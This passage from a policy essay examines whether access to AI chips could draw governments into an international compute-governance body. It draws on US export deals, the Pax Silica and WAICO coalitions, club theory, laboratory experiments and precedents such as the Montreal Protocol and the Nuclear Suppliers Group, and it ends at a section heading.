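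The doubled cap is the closest any government has come to offering chips in return for joining common rules. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. It said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". By then, no government had publicly signed an agreement to double its cap.

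The rule put ten EU members in the top tier and 17 in the middle one, and the European Commission objected to unequal treatment within a single market. Four months is too short to tell whether middle-tier governments would eventually have signed, but the reaction suggests that ranking countries offends allies placed in a lower tier, even if most of them would never have reached the cap. A compute body that offered every country the same terms would avoid that grievance.

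### Chips for the Gulf

The Trump administration replaced the tiers with separate deals. In May 2025 it agreed with the United Arab Emirates on a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the country could import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. About a fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. In November the US Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to G42, and the same number to the Saudi company Humain.

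The Gulf buyers accepted real conditions. G42 told the *Financial Times* in December 2023 that it was cutting its ties to Chinese hardware suppliers because it could not work with both sides. Four months later, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company under security terms that the American and Emirati governments supported. In the 2025 deal, the Emirates promised to bring their national security rules closer to American ones, prevent the diversion of chips, and finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. The November licences also set security and reporting requirements for G42 and Humain.

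G42 is the best evidence that chip access can change an importer's behaviour, because it gave up existing suppliers while it could still have bought Chinese equipment. The announced conditions protected American technology and brought in American investment, but none limited what the buyers could train or required a law on frontier AI. A cap on training would therefore be a new kind of demand, while a duty to report where chips are would fit with the existing conditions, since the United States already wants to know whether chips have gone missing.

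The deals also rewarded favours unrelated to AI. In July 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) appeared alongside news that the United States had relaxed chip curbs for the Emirates after their support in a conflict with Iran. Such exemptions would weaken a suppliers' club that depended on Washington.

### Founding and growth of Pax Silica

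The United States has since gathered many of its partners into a coalition called Pax Silica. It began on 12 December 2025, when the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed a declaration on secure supply chains for AI. The declaration is non-binding (Ng, 2025, *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*) and covers infrastructure such as fibre-optic cables and data centres.

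Qatar and the United Arab Emirates became the eighth and ninth signatories of the Pax Silica in January, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). India followed on 20 February. In *India Signs the Pax Silica*, Bhandari (2026) had half expected India to join, but not so soon, because it was absent from the founding only ten weeks earlier. Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway signed by early May.

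Ten more joined around a summit in Washington in June. Five were Latin American (Panama, Chile, Argentina, El Salvador and Costa Rica), four were European (the Netherlands, Germany, Greece and the EU), and one was Kazakhstan. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Italy signed at the end of July. By August the declaration had 25 signatories, up from seven at the start, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026).

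All five chip-supplying states are therefore connected to the coalition, though Taiwan is not a signatory. The Netherlands attended the first summit but took half a year to sign, while Dutch officials and companies worried about further limits on ASML's sales to China. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe's lack of a common semiconductor policy weakens its bargaining power. If so, the EU and the Netherlands might have gained more by negotiating together in December than by signing in the same week in June.

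### What membership requires and brings

Members have taken on no binding duties. At the June summit, 35 countries also signed a separate statement on AI that favours growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). This conflicts with the purpose of a compute body. The United States has used its position in the chip supply chain to win governments' support for light regulation, and some of them might later cite the statement as a reason to refuse inspections.

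The benefits of joining Pax Silica are mostly prospective. The consultancy BowerGroupAsia, in *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*, expected members to gain advanced chips, other American AI technology and some relief from export controls, but the declaration guarantees none of these. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) refers more generally to new opportunities for European business. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, noted that there were no clear public-private partnerships yet, and thought that investment announcements or money from Congress before the first anniversary would make the initiative more credible.

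Prokerala's *AI security* (2026) lists some projects that have followed: a $50 million aid package for Panama, a manufacturing curriculum developed with Stanford University, and an economic security zone in the Philippines. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, described the coalition as flexible and said members could help shape its priorities.

Panama's money is for "Pax Pass", the part of the coalition that most resembles a compute registry. Tanner and colleagues say the platform would record the credentials and origin of shipments of chips, AI infrastructure and critical minerals, link to existing customs and port systems, and let approved goods through faster. If the pilot in Panama's ports works, it could extend to other members. The platform would track goods only in transit, so it would not show who used a chip after delivery. Still, it offers importers the speed they want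 in exchange for information that a compute body would need.

In November 2026 the coalition asked for a little more with the San Francisco Declaration, which commits its signatories to treat the protection of critical technology supply chains as a shared endeavour, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). One aim is to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists ten signatories: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

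Those are the first ten states to join Pax Silica. None of the 15 later signatories, which include the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, is on the list. The United States may have invited only the early members, so the others' absence doesn't prove that they refused. But it fits a pattern in other AI agreements, where fewer governments sign when the text comes closer to requiring something. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in China's official Science and Technology Daily, called the ten "an exclusive small circle".

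### Comparing the rosters of Pax Silica and WAICO

If chip access determined which coalition a government joined, the states that most wanted American chips should be in Pax Silica, and those with no hope of getting them should be in WAICO. The tiers of the January 2025 Diffusion Rule allow a rough check, because they show how much access Washington intended each country to have.

*Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026) lists the members of both groups as of July. Its WAICO list omits Pakistan, which Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) includes. Adding Pakistan and the eight states that signed two weeks later brings the list to 37 of WAICO's 38 founders, including Oman and Nicaragua. The table sorts the members of both groups by the tier each state would have had.

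| Tier in January 2025 | Pax Silica signatories | Named WAICO founders |
|---|---|---|
| Top, no national cap | 11 | 0 |
| Middle, capped | 13 | At most 27 |
| Bottom, almost no access | 0 | At least 10 |
| The EU, whose members were split | 1 | 0 |

The top and bottom rows fit the claim. States that could buy chips freely stayed out of WAICO, and states under a US arms embargo had no access to lose by joining. But the first group are US allies and the second are US adversaries, so they might have divided the same way even if access to chips had not been an issue.

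The middle row is a fairer test, and it does not support the claim well. These states had some access and could hope for more, yet about twice as many joined WAICO as joined Pax Silica. Many of them are poor countries that would not have bought 50,000 chips, and Washington probably did not invite most of them. The Emirates, Qatar, India, Israel and Singapore, all middle-tier states in Pax Silica, have large plans for data centres, but Costa Rica and El Salvador, also middle-tier members, do not.

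Malaysia's choice is harder to explain by chip access. It joined only WAICO, although it has a lot to lose in the American supply chain. Starr cites an IMF report that ranks Malaysia fourth in the world in net exports of AI-related hardware. Either the Malaysian government expected no punishment for joining, or it thought the benefits were worth the risk.

Membership has also not determined who receives chips. Saudi Arabia is on neither roster, yet the Saudi company Humain received permission on the same day as the Emirati company G42 to buy the same number of chips. The Emirates joined Pax Silica two months after that approval. A government watching the Gulf would conclude that it needed a good relationship with Washington, and that joining the coalition might help that relationship but could not replace it.

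Kazakhstan is the only country to have joined both the American and Chinese initiatives, according to RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side*. It signed the American declaration on 26 June and the Chinese agreement 20 days later. According to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, Kazakhstan needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules. RFE/RL reports that Washington is now signalling that a country may not be able to stay on both sides.

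Others would like to keep the same freedom. Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, said that WAICO was "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, told parliament that the country had an invitation to WAICO and would weigh it alongside its other partnerships. Experts quoted in AsiaOne's *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) think governments may not be able to choose freely for much longer.

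If the United States demanded that governments choose between WAICO and American chips, the membership lists would be better evidence of how much chip access matters to them. If Kazakhstan left WAICO to keep its access to American chips, and Singapore declined its invitation for the same reason, chip access would clearly have outweighed what China offered. The demand might also split the potential members of a compute body into two groups before it existed, because a government that had given up cooperation with China to please Washington would find it awkward to join a body that needed China.

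### How far China has replaced American chips

China began to subsidise its chip industry years before the 2022 export controls, so its wish for self-sufficiency predates them. The controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips that they would otherwise have avoided as slower and harder to program. In 2025 the Chinese government also discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that the controls still allowed.

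China's largest AI data centres remain far behind the largest in the United States. Epoch AI, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), estimated on 6 November that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Horinger is among the largest AI data centres in China, and Colossus 2 is the largest in the world. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones do less work per unit of energy. China has plenty of electricity, so power is not the obstacle.

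Comparing two sites may exaggerate the gap between the countries. China had 15 per cent of world AI compute in October 2025, about a fifth of the American share. Part of that came from Nvidia chips, some of which Chinese companies had bought when the rules allowed it and some in breach of the rules. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

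Chinese chips are already good enough for some AI work. In December 2026 the AI developer DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Answering users' questions is easier to move to new hardware than training is, because it divides into many small jobs that need little communication between chips. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that China has also built the world's fastest supercomputer, LineShine, entirely from domestic chips.

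Chinese developers could also get round the controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. The US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips abroad, unnamed sources told The Business Times for *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

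Moonshot's estimate suggests that access to American chips was still worth a lot to Chinese developers in late 2026, so that would be the time to offer it in exchange for joining a compute body. The Chinese government may value this access less than its companies do, because it also wants them to keep buying from Huawei. It ordered few of the H200 chips that Washington was willing to sell. Beijing would have little reason to slow its own programme unless negotiators offered something better than the H200 and promised that sales would continue for years.

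China has started to build leverage of its own. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

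The draft gives Beijing a legal means to attach conditions to Chinese AI, much as Washington does with chips. The open-source exemption limits this power, because China cannot withhold a model that people have already downloaded. If Chinese developers began to keep their best models closed, WAICO's members could face conditions on technology they had expected to receive freely. An importer might then be able to bargain between two suppliers with different terms. A compute body whose founders included only one of those suppliers would be less attractive to importers.

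### How long the leverage lasts

Even without Chinese chips, better algorithms let a country reach a given capability with fewer chips. Kaplan wrote on 4 December 2026 that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

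About 40,000 H100 chips can perform 10^26 operations in ten weeks. The table shows how many chips the same developer would need in later years for an equally capable model, at two estimates of algorithmic progress. The slower estimate is the threefold annual gain that MIRI's draft treaty cites. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated the faster rate, about sixfold a year.

| Years later | Chips needed at threefold progress | Chips needed at sixfold progress |
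|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 1 | 13,300 | 6,700 |
| 2 | 4,400 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 190 |

Even the Diffusion Rule's caps would have been too loose to stop a determined government. With 50,000 H100s, a middle-tier country could have performed 10^26 operations in eight weeks. The United States licensed 35,000 GB300 chips to G42, each about two and a half times as fast as an H100, and these could perform the same number of operations in about five weeks. The Emirates would also need researchers and methods to build a frontier model in that time. But once a supplier has sold that many chips, it can't prevent a training run of that size by refusing the next shipment.

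However, the table holds ability constant, and most governments want more than last year's best model. Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it for experiments as well as for the final training run. Countries also need chips to run models for millions of users. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for one model, but they may raise total demand by making each chip more useful.

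Better algorithms therefore worsen an existing weakness in Belfield's plan, which has less leverage over a single dangerous project than over a country with long-term ambitions in AI. A suppliers' club might keep most commercial powers as members for many years but lose its leverage over a small secret project within two or three.

When the US government sells chips in return for investment or military support, it loses some leverage, because the buyer then needs the next chips slightly less. If founders intend to use chips to recruit members, they would therefore do better to attach reporting duties to current sales than to wait for a treaty.

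### Joining because staying out got worse

Dozens of governments could join a compute body for chip access without considering the body worth having. In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber argued that some states have "go-it-alone power", meaning that they can gain by cooperating among themselves even if others stay out. Once they do so, the others can no longer keep the world as it was, and can only join or face the new arrangement from outside.

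Export controls can lead a government to join a club that makes it worse off. Suppose a country can buy chips freely, and this is worth 10 to it. The suppliers then form a club and restrict sales to outsiders, which reduces the value of staying out to 2. Members get full access to chips, but reporting, inspections and limits reduce the value of membership to 7. The government joins because 7 is better than 2, but it is 3 worse off than before the club existed and would vote to abolish the club if it could.

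Gruber argued that Mexico sought a North American free trade agreement largely because Canada and the United States had already concluded one in 1988, which threatened to divert trade and investment away from Mexico. Mexican leaders would have preferred that the earlier agreement not exist. He gave a similar account of European monetary cooperation, in which France and Germany could go ahead together and weaker partners such as Italy had to choose between joining them and being left behind.

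The example also shows why reluctant members make an agreement fragile. If Chinese chips raised the value of staying out from 2 to 8, the country would leave, even though the club itself had not changed. A member that joined for protection from dangerous AI would have more reason to stay. Founders who recruited mainly through restrictions might therefore keep a large membership for several years, then lose many members at once when a rival supplier caught up.

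Gruber's argument fits the Dutch and G42 cases better than it fits WAICO. The Dutch government aligned with American controls partly because the United States could otherwise have used its own law to restrict ASML's sales, so keeping the status quo was no longer an option. G42 dropped its Chinese suppliers at a time when it needed American licences to get the chips it wanted, a requirement that had applied to the Gulf states only since 2023. WAICO's founders faced no new restriction if they stayed out, so it is easier to believe that they joined willingly, although they agreed to very little.

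Go-it-alone power also affects who could found a compute body. Chip suppliers have this power as long as they can earn enough from each other's markets and are willing to lose some sales. The United States and China would have even more together. A coalition of middle powers would have much less, because outsiders could keep buying chips and building models without it. The coalition would have to attract members with benefits or persuasion, which is slower but means members join willingly.

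Defenders of a suppliers' club can object to the example's starting point. No country is entitled to advanced chips, and a supplier that sells them only to responsible buyers has not necessarily harmed anyone. If untracked chips put every country at risk, the figure of 10 leaves out the danger of letting anyone buy them freely. A government that valued safety at 4 might prefer the club to the world before it. The objection is sound on fairness, but founders would still need to know how many members preferred the club to what came before, because that would determine how many stayed when they had alternatives.

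Governments' statements would not settle whether export controls led them to join. A minister might placate Beijing or voters at home by claiming that Washington forced the decision, or might praise the body to get more chips. How governments behaved after the controls eased would be better evidence. The withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule might have provided such evidence, but no government had yet joined anything under the rule, and the older licence requirements for the Gulf stayed in place.

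### An offer that no supplier has made

No government has yet offered chips in return for membership of a body that records, inspects or limits compute. The offers on record were instead made in return for restrictions on a rival, protection against diversion, investment in the United States, or political support. They were also tied to military protection and trade, so no one can tell how much of each government's response was due to chips. Offers that governments refused in private would not appear in the record, which makes chip access look more persuasive than it may have been.

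A fair test would offer similar importers the same access on different terms. If half of them could buy chips under an ordinary licence, and the other half only after joining a registry, the difference in how many accepted would show how many customers a supplier loses because of the duty to report. No government will run that experiment deliberately, but Pax Pass could come close to it if the platform spreads beyond Panama, since some members would presumably adopt the tracking in exchange for faster shipments while others kept to the ordinary route.

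## Whether small founding groups grow

A compute body will probably begin without some of the states it needs, whoever founds it. Founders could write strict rules for a few members and try to attract the rest later. Or they could admit every willing state under light rules, as WAICO did, and tighten the rules after those states join. Nobody has tried either approach with compute, so the evidence comes from theory, laboratory games and agreements on other subjects.

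### Admitting the most committed states first

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argue for starting small in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*. They expect an organisation to achieve deeper cooperation, meaning larger changes in what its members do, if the states that want most from it set it up and admit others as they become willing to meet its standard.

Suppose five states prefer rules with a strictness of 9, 8, 6, 3 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. If all five found the body and decide by majority, they will settle on 6, the middle preference. If only the first three found it, they will settle on 8, and can admit the other two once those governments accept that level.

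The founders must also protect their standard from the newcomers. Under simple majority rule, the five members would vote to return the standard to 6. If any change needs four votes out of five, the standard stays at 8, because only three members want it lower. But a compute body would have to revise its thresholds often, and the four-vote rule would also make them hard to tighten. A better rule would require four votes only to loosen a threshold.

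Gilligan (2004) illustrates the argument with the European Community. Its six founders agreed to a degree of integration in 1957 that less enthusiastic neighbours would have refused. The Community has since grown into the EU, with 27 members, although the first new members joined only after 16 years. But Gilligan objects that a larger membership makes cooperation shallower only if every member has to adopt the same policy. If members can accept different levels of obligation, a reluctant state can join without holding the others back.

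For compute, the larger problem is that the states most eager to join may own little of it. Suppose a strict body scores 8 for depth and covers 10 per cent of the world's compute, while a light one scores 3 and covers 90 per cent. Multiplying depth by coverage gives 0.8 for the strict body and 2.7 for the light one. Starting strict is therefore better only if something later draws in the large holders of compute.

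### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus proposed using tariffs to draw in non-members. In *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015), each member keeps a minimum price on its carbon dioxide emissions, and all members put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and tested 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices with 11 tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. For each version, a computer picked regions at random and let them join or leave the club if all of those switching gained, until it could find no other group that would gain by switching.

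| Carbon price per tonne | Tariff on non-members | Regions that join, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 0% | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 3% | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with changing membership |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with changing membership |

In Nordhaus's simulations, no region joined without a tariff. He also ran a test that started with the industrialised countries that had accepted binding targets at Kyoto, but gave them no way to penalise outsiders, and cooperation collapsed in every simulation.

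For example, with a carbon price of $25 and the other rich countries already members, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining if there were no tariff. A 4 per cent tariff would turn this into a gain of $44.1 billion, because as a member it would avoid $15.6 billion of losses from other countries' tariffs and gain $36.7 billion by imposing its own.

The club fails at a high carbon price because joining costs more while the penalty for staying out stays the same. A large country might set a price equal to a tenth of the global damage out of self-interest. Joining would then raise its price from $2.50 to $25 under the lower target, but from $10 to $100 under the higher one, and each further cut in emissions costs more than the last. Similarly, access to chips might be enough to bring most importers into a registry but far too little to persuade them to accept a cap on training.

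Two of Nordhaus's assumptions fit compute poorly. He assumes that members of the climate club profit from penalising outsiders. This profit accounts for about 70 per cent of the change in the American result. He also includes among the conditions for a successful club that members can exclude outsiders at little cost to themselves. But a chip supplier that refuses a sale loses revenue, unless it has other customers waiting.

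The model also assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, and Nordhaus would amend trade law to ensure this. China has already responded to chip controls by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, and would be unlikely to give up that option before a club it distrusted had formed.

Nordhaus left out payments between members because they can destabilize a coalition. Three members might share a gain of 300 equally until two of them agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of the two more than 110, and any new division can be undone the same way. Founders of a compute body who intend to share chips or money should therefore settle the formula before they admit anyone. Nordhaus makes an exception for the poorest countries, excusing them from the full obligations until their incomes rise.

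### Trade penalties in the laboratory

*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) tested trade penalties on 600 students at two German universities. Students played in groups of five and repeatedly chose whether to contribute to a common benefit. Each contribution helped the group but left the player who made it worse off. A group could vote to link contributions to trade. If it did, contributors and non-contributors would impose tariffs on each other.

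With the link in place, a player did better by contributing once enough others did. When the gains from trade were large, three other contributors were enough, and contributing then earned 17 points while refusing earned 14. When the gains were small, all four others had to contribute, and contributing then earned only one point more than refusing, 14 rather than 13.

The experiment compared two ways of deciding whether to impose the link. In half of the groups in the table below, a single player could impose it. In the other half, the link needed three votes when the gains from trade were large and four when they were small, and everyone who voted for it had to contribute. Each row covers 20 groups.

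| Gains from trade | Votes needed | Groups that linked at the first vote | Groups that linked at the last vote | Players contributing in linked groups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1 | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| Large | 3, with commitment | 50% | 95% | 99% |
| Small | 1 | 100% | 75% | 72% |
| Small | 4, with commitment | 40% | 75% | 100% |

Groups in which one player could act alone started sooner but failed more often, and they rarely recovered. In 15 of 18 failures, the group either kept failing or gave up the link. Groups that needed several votes started slowly but then almost always succeeded. Barrett and Dannenberg also ran a version with the same voting thresholds but no binding duty to contribute, and it did no better than letting one player decide, so the duty mattered more than the vote itself.

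For a compute body, this supports a clause that delays any restriction on outsiders until the members control enough of the chip supply to make joining worthwhile. The right threshold is much harder to find in practice than in a game with identical players and known payoffs, because a government would have to guess how much its rivals valued chips and whether they could soon make their own.

Penalties look less attractive when they hurt both sides. Casari and Tavoni (2024), in *Climate clubs in the laboratory*, had 315 students play 30 rounds in groups of one large, one medium and one small player. Club members had to fine those who did not contribute, at a small cost to themselves, and the targets could retaliate. Each fine took 8 points from a small player but only 2 from a large one.

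The club raised the share of contributions from 44 to 56 per cent, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. But average earnings fell from 14.8 to 13.7 points a round, because fines and retaliation took away more points than cooperation added. Small players' earnings fell from 15.3 to 12.8 points, while large players' rose slightly. About 60 per cent of those who refused to contribute chose to retaliate if anyone fined them.

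A chip embargo could divide states in a similar way. A small importer would suffer most and have little means to retaliate, while a large one could retaliate or build its own supply. Founders who judged their club by how many states joined might think its rules were attractive, when small importers had joined because they could not withstand the embargo.

One experiment favours a broad start. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, found that players often came close to the best result for the group when all of them had to negotiate a lowest common denominator, a modest duty that even the least willing player accepts. But no one can require a sovereign state to negotiate, and the experiment otherwise confirmed the pessimistic theory about coalitions that players join by choice.

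### When nobody knows where the danger begins

If governments feared the same disaster, they might cooperate without penalties. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this with 400 students in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten tokens at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every token paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but each player lost €15 if the group bought too few. Before buying, players announced how much they planned to contribute.

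When players knew that the group needed 150 tokens to avoid the loss, eight of ten groups succeeded. When they knew the target but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, all ten groups succeeded. But when the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200 tokens, groups bought only 77 on average and all of them suffered the loss. The same happened when players knew neither the target nor the size of the loss.

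The payoffs explain the collapse. A player who buys one fewer of the expensive tokens saves €0.95, net of the €0.05 it would have paid back. If the group has exactly the 150 tokens it needs, that missing token triggers a loss of €15. If the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200 and the group has planned to buy 200, one missing token raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, an expected loss of €0.15. That is less than the €0.95 saved, so every player has a reason to buy less.

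In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) used five treatments and 500 students to look for the dividing line, which falls where the range of possible targets is about 16 tokens wide.

| Tokens the group needs | Expected loss to a player from buying one fewer | Groups certain to avoid the disaster, out of 10 | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
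|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.00 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down once the target was uncertain by about 7 per cent either way. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, agree that theory and experiments show that such uncertainty hinders cooperation. The uncertainty is much greater for AI, since advocates of an agreement have proposed training thresholds that differ by a factor of 10,000. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that how advanced systems fail may be fundamentally unpredictable.

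A compute body could set a precise cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest leaving a substantial safety margin and lowering the cap whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. Members would then know the rule, but a government could still believe that slightly exceeding it was harmless. Fear alone is therefore unlikely to hold a large membership together, and the body would need some other penalty or benefit.

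In the experiments, players cooperated just as well when nobody knew exactly how bad the disaster would be, as long as they knew the point at which it would begin. Scientific advisers may therefore do more for cooperation by studying which systems are dangerous than by improving estimates of the damage.

### How four small groups grew

Four agreements that began with a limited group of states show how slow growth can be.

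| | Founders | Later membership | Years taken | Main inducement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 24 states and the European Community, 1987 | Every UN member, 2009 | 22 | Trade ban on outsiders, a delay for poorer states, and a fund |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 7 states, 1975 | 48, 2013 | 38 | A say in export rules and better standing in nuclear trade |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 7 states, 1987 | 35, 2016 | 29 | Easier trade in space technology and relief from some US sanctions |
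| Financial Action Task Force | 15 states and the European Commission, 1989 | 40, 2023 | 34 | A public list of jurisdictions with weak controls |

The Montreal Protocol gained almost eight members a year. The two export-control groups gained about one a year, partly because they restrict who can join. At that pace, a compute body with five founders would have about 15 members after a decade. A slow start might be acceptable if the early members included the main holders of compute, but probably not otherwise.

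### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators, aerosols and foams. It followed the Vienna Convention of 1985, which set no limits on CFCs. This shallow agreement led to a deeper one about two and a half years later, although states could join the convention without joining the protocol.

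The protocol could enter into force only after ratification by at least 11 parties that together accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption in 1986, so a group of small countries could not have started it alone. The parties met both conditions in time for 1 January 1989, the earliest date the text allowed.

From 1990, parties to the Montreal Protocol had to stop importing CFCs from states outside it. In 1993 they also stopped exporting CFCs to those states and importing listed products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A non-party could avoid these restrictions by showing that it met the protocol's limits anyway. The parties considered also banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, but decided that this was not feasible. A compute body that tried to ban goods made with unlicensed AI would face the same difficulty.

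Barrett and Dannenberg argue that the trade ban created a tipping point, and that the parties chose the conditions for entry into force with that point in mind. They cite a 2015 study by Wagner, which found that the ban made early ratifications cause later ones. Each new party left outsiders with fewer countries to trade with.

China and India needed more persuasion. The Montreal Protocol let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year delay their cuts by ten years. At that rate, the two countries, with about two billion people between them, could have used 600,000 tonnes a year, around half of world use in 1986. They also made their own CFCs, so the trade ban threatened them less than it did a small importer.

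In June 1990 the parties agreed in London to create a fund to pay developing countries' additional costs. It would have $160 million for its first three years, and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China acceded in June 1991 and India in June 1992. The sequence suggests the money mattered, but the trade restrictions were tightening in the same years, so it is unclear from the record how much each contributed.

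Members also made the protocol stricter as more countries joined. The 1987 text required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties decided to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved rich countries' deadline up to 1996. They were able to keep tightening the limits partly because industry was developing replacements that made each further step cheaper.

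Helpfully, few companies can make leading-edge AI chips, just as few could make CFCs. But while substitutes for CFCs made restraint easier, because they cooled refrigerators without harming the ozone layer, a substitute for an Nvidia chip makes restraint harder to enforce, because it can train the same dangerous model.

China's position resembles the one it held in 1990, when it could make its own CFCs and the parties to the Montreal Protocol had to offer it money as well as threaten its trade. A compute body would probably have to do the same, but the price would be far higher. At 2025 prices, the protocol's full $240 million fund would buy fewer than 8,000 H100 chips. CFCs also had little military value, whereas a government that accepted limits on compute might fear for its security.

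### Nuclear suppliers

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a closer match for a chip suppliers' club. India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, partly with materials that other countries had supplied for peaceful use. The next year, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting in London to agree on conditions for nuclear exports. The United States and the Soviet Union helped found the group despite their Cold War rivalry because neither wanted more states to have nuclear weapons.

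The group published its guidelines in 1978 and then held no full meeting until 1991. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the members extended their controls to dual-use goods. They also agreed to sell major nuclear items only to the recognised nuclear powers and to states that placed all their nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. The group had grown by the time it adopted these stricter rules, but it did so only in response to the discovery in Iraq, after 13 years of near inactivity.

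In 2008, at the urging of the United States, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India, a large customer, from its safeguards condition. This let India buy nuclear fuel and reactors without joining. India applied for membership in 2016, but China objected, and the group decides by consensus. The founders of a compute body could likewise lose their leverage if they exempted an important chip buyer.

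The nuclear suppliers could recover from a long pause because nuclear technology changed slowly. A compute body could not rely on having 13 years to recover from a weak start, because chips lose their value within years and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Belfield acknowledges that his case for controlling chips would be much weaker if developers could spread training across many sites, or if more computing power stopped producing better models.

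### Missile technology

The G7 states founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987. Members promise to be especially reluctant to export rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The regime has no treaty or inspectorate, and each government decides on its own exports.

Membership in the Missile Technology Control Regime became more attractive in 1990, when the United States passed a law that punished companies for trading in controlled missile technology but exempted exports that member governments had approved. Argentina gave up a ballistic missile project and joined in 1993. South Korea joined in 2001, after the United States agreed to let it build longer-range missiles. India followed in 2016. The regime therefore attracted states that wanted access to technology or good relations with the United States.

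The Missile Technology Control Regime did not attract the states that most wanted missiles to threaten their neighbours. North Korea stayed out and sold missiles to other non-members, including Iran and Pakistan. China applied in 2004, but the members did not admit it because they doubted its export controls. If governments come to see frontier AI mainly as a military technology, the same could happen to a compute body, and cooperative importers might join while the states with the most worrying programmes stay out.

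### Financial rules

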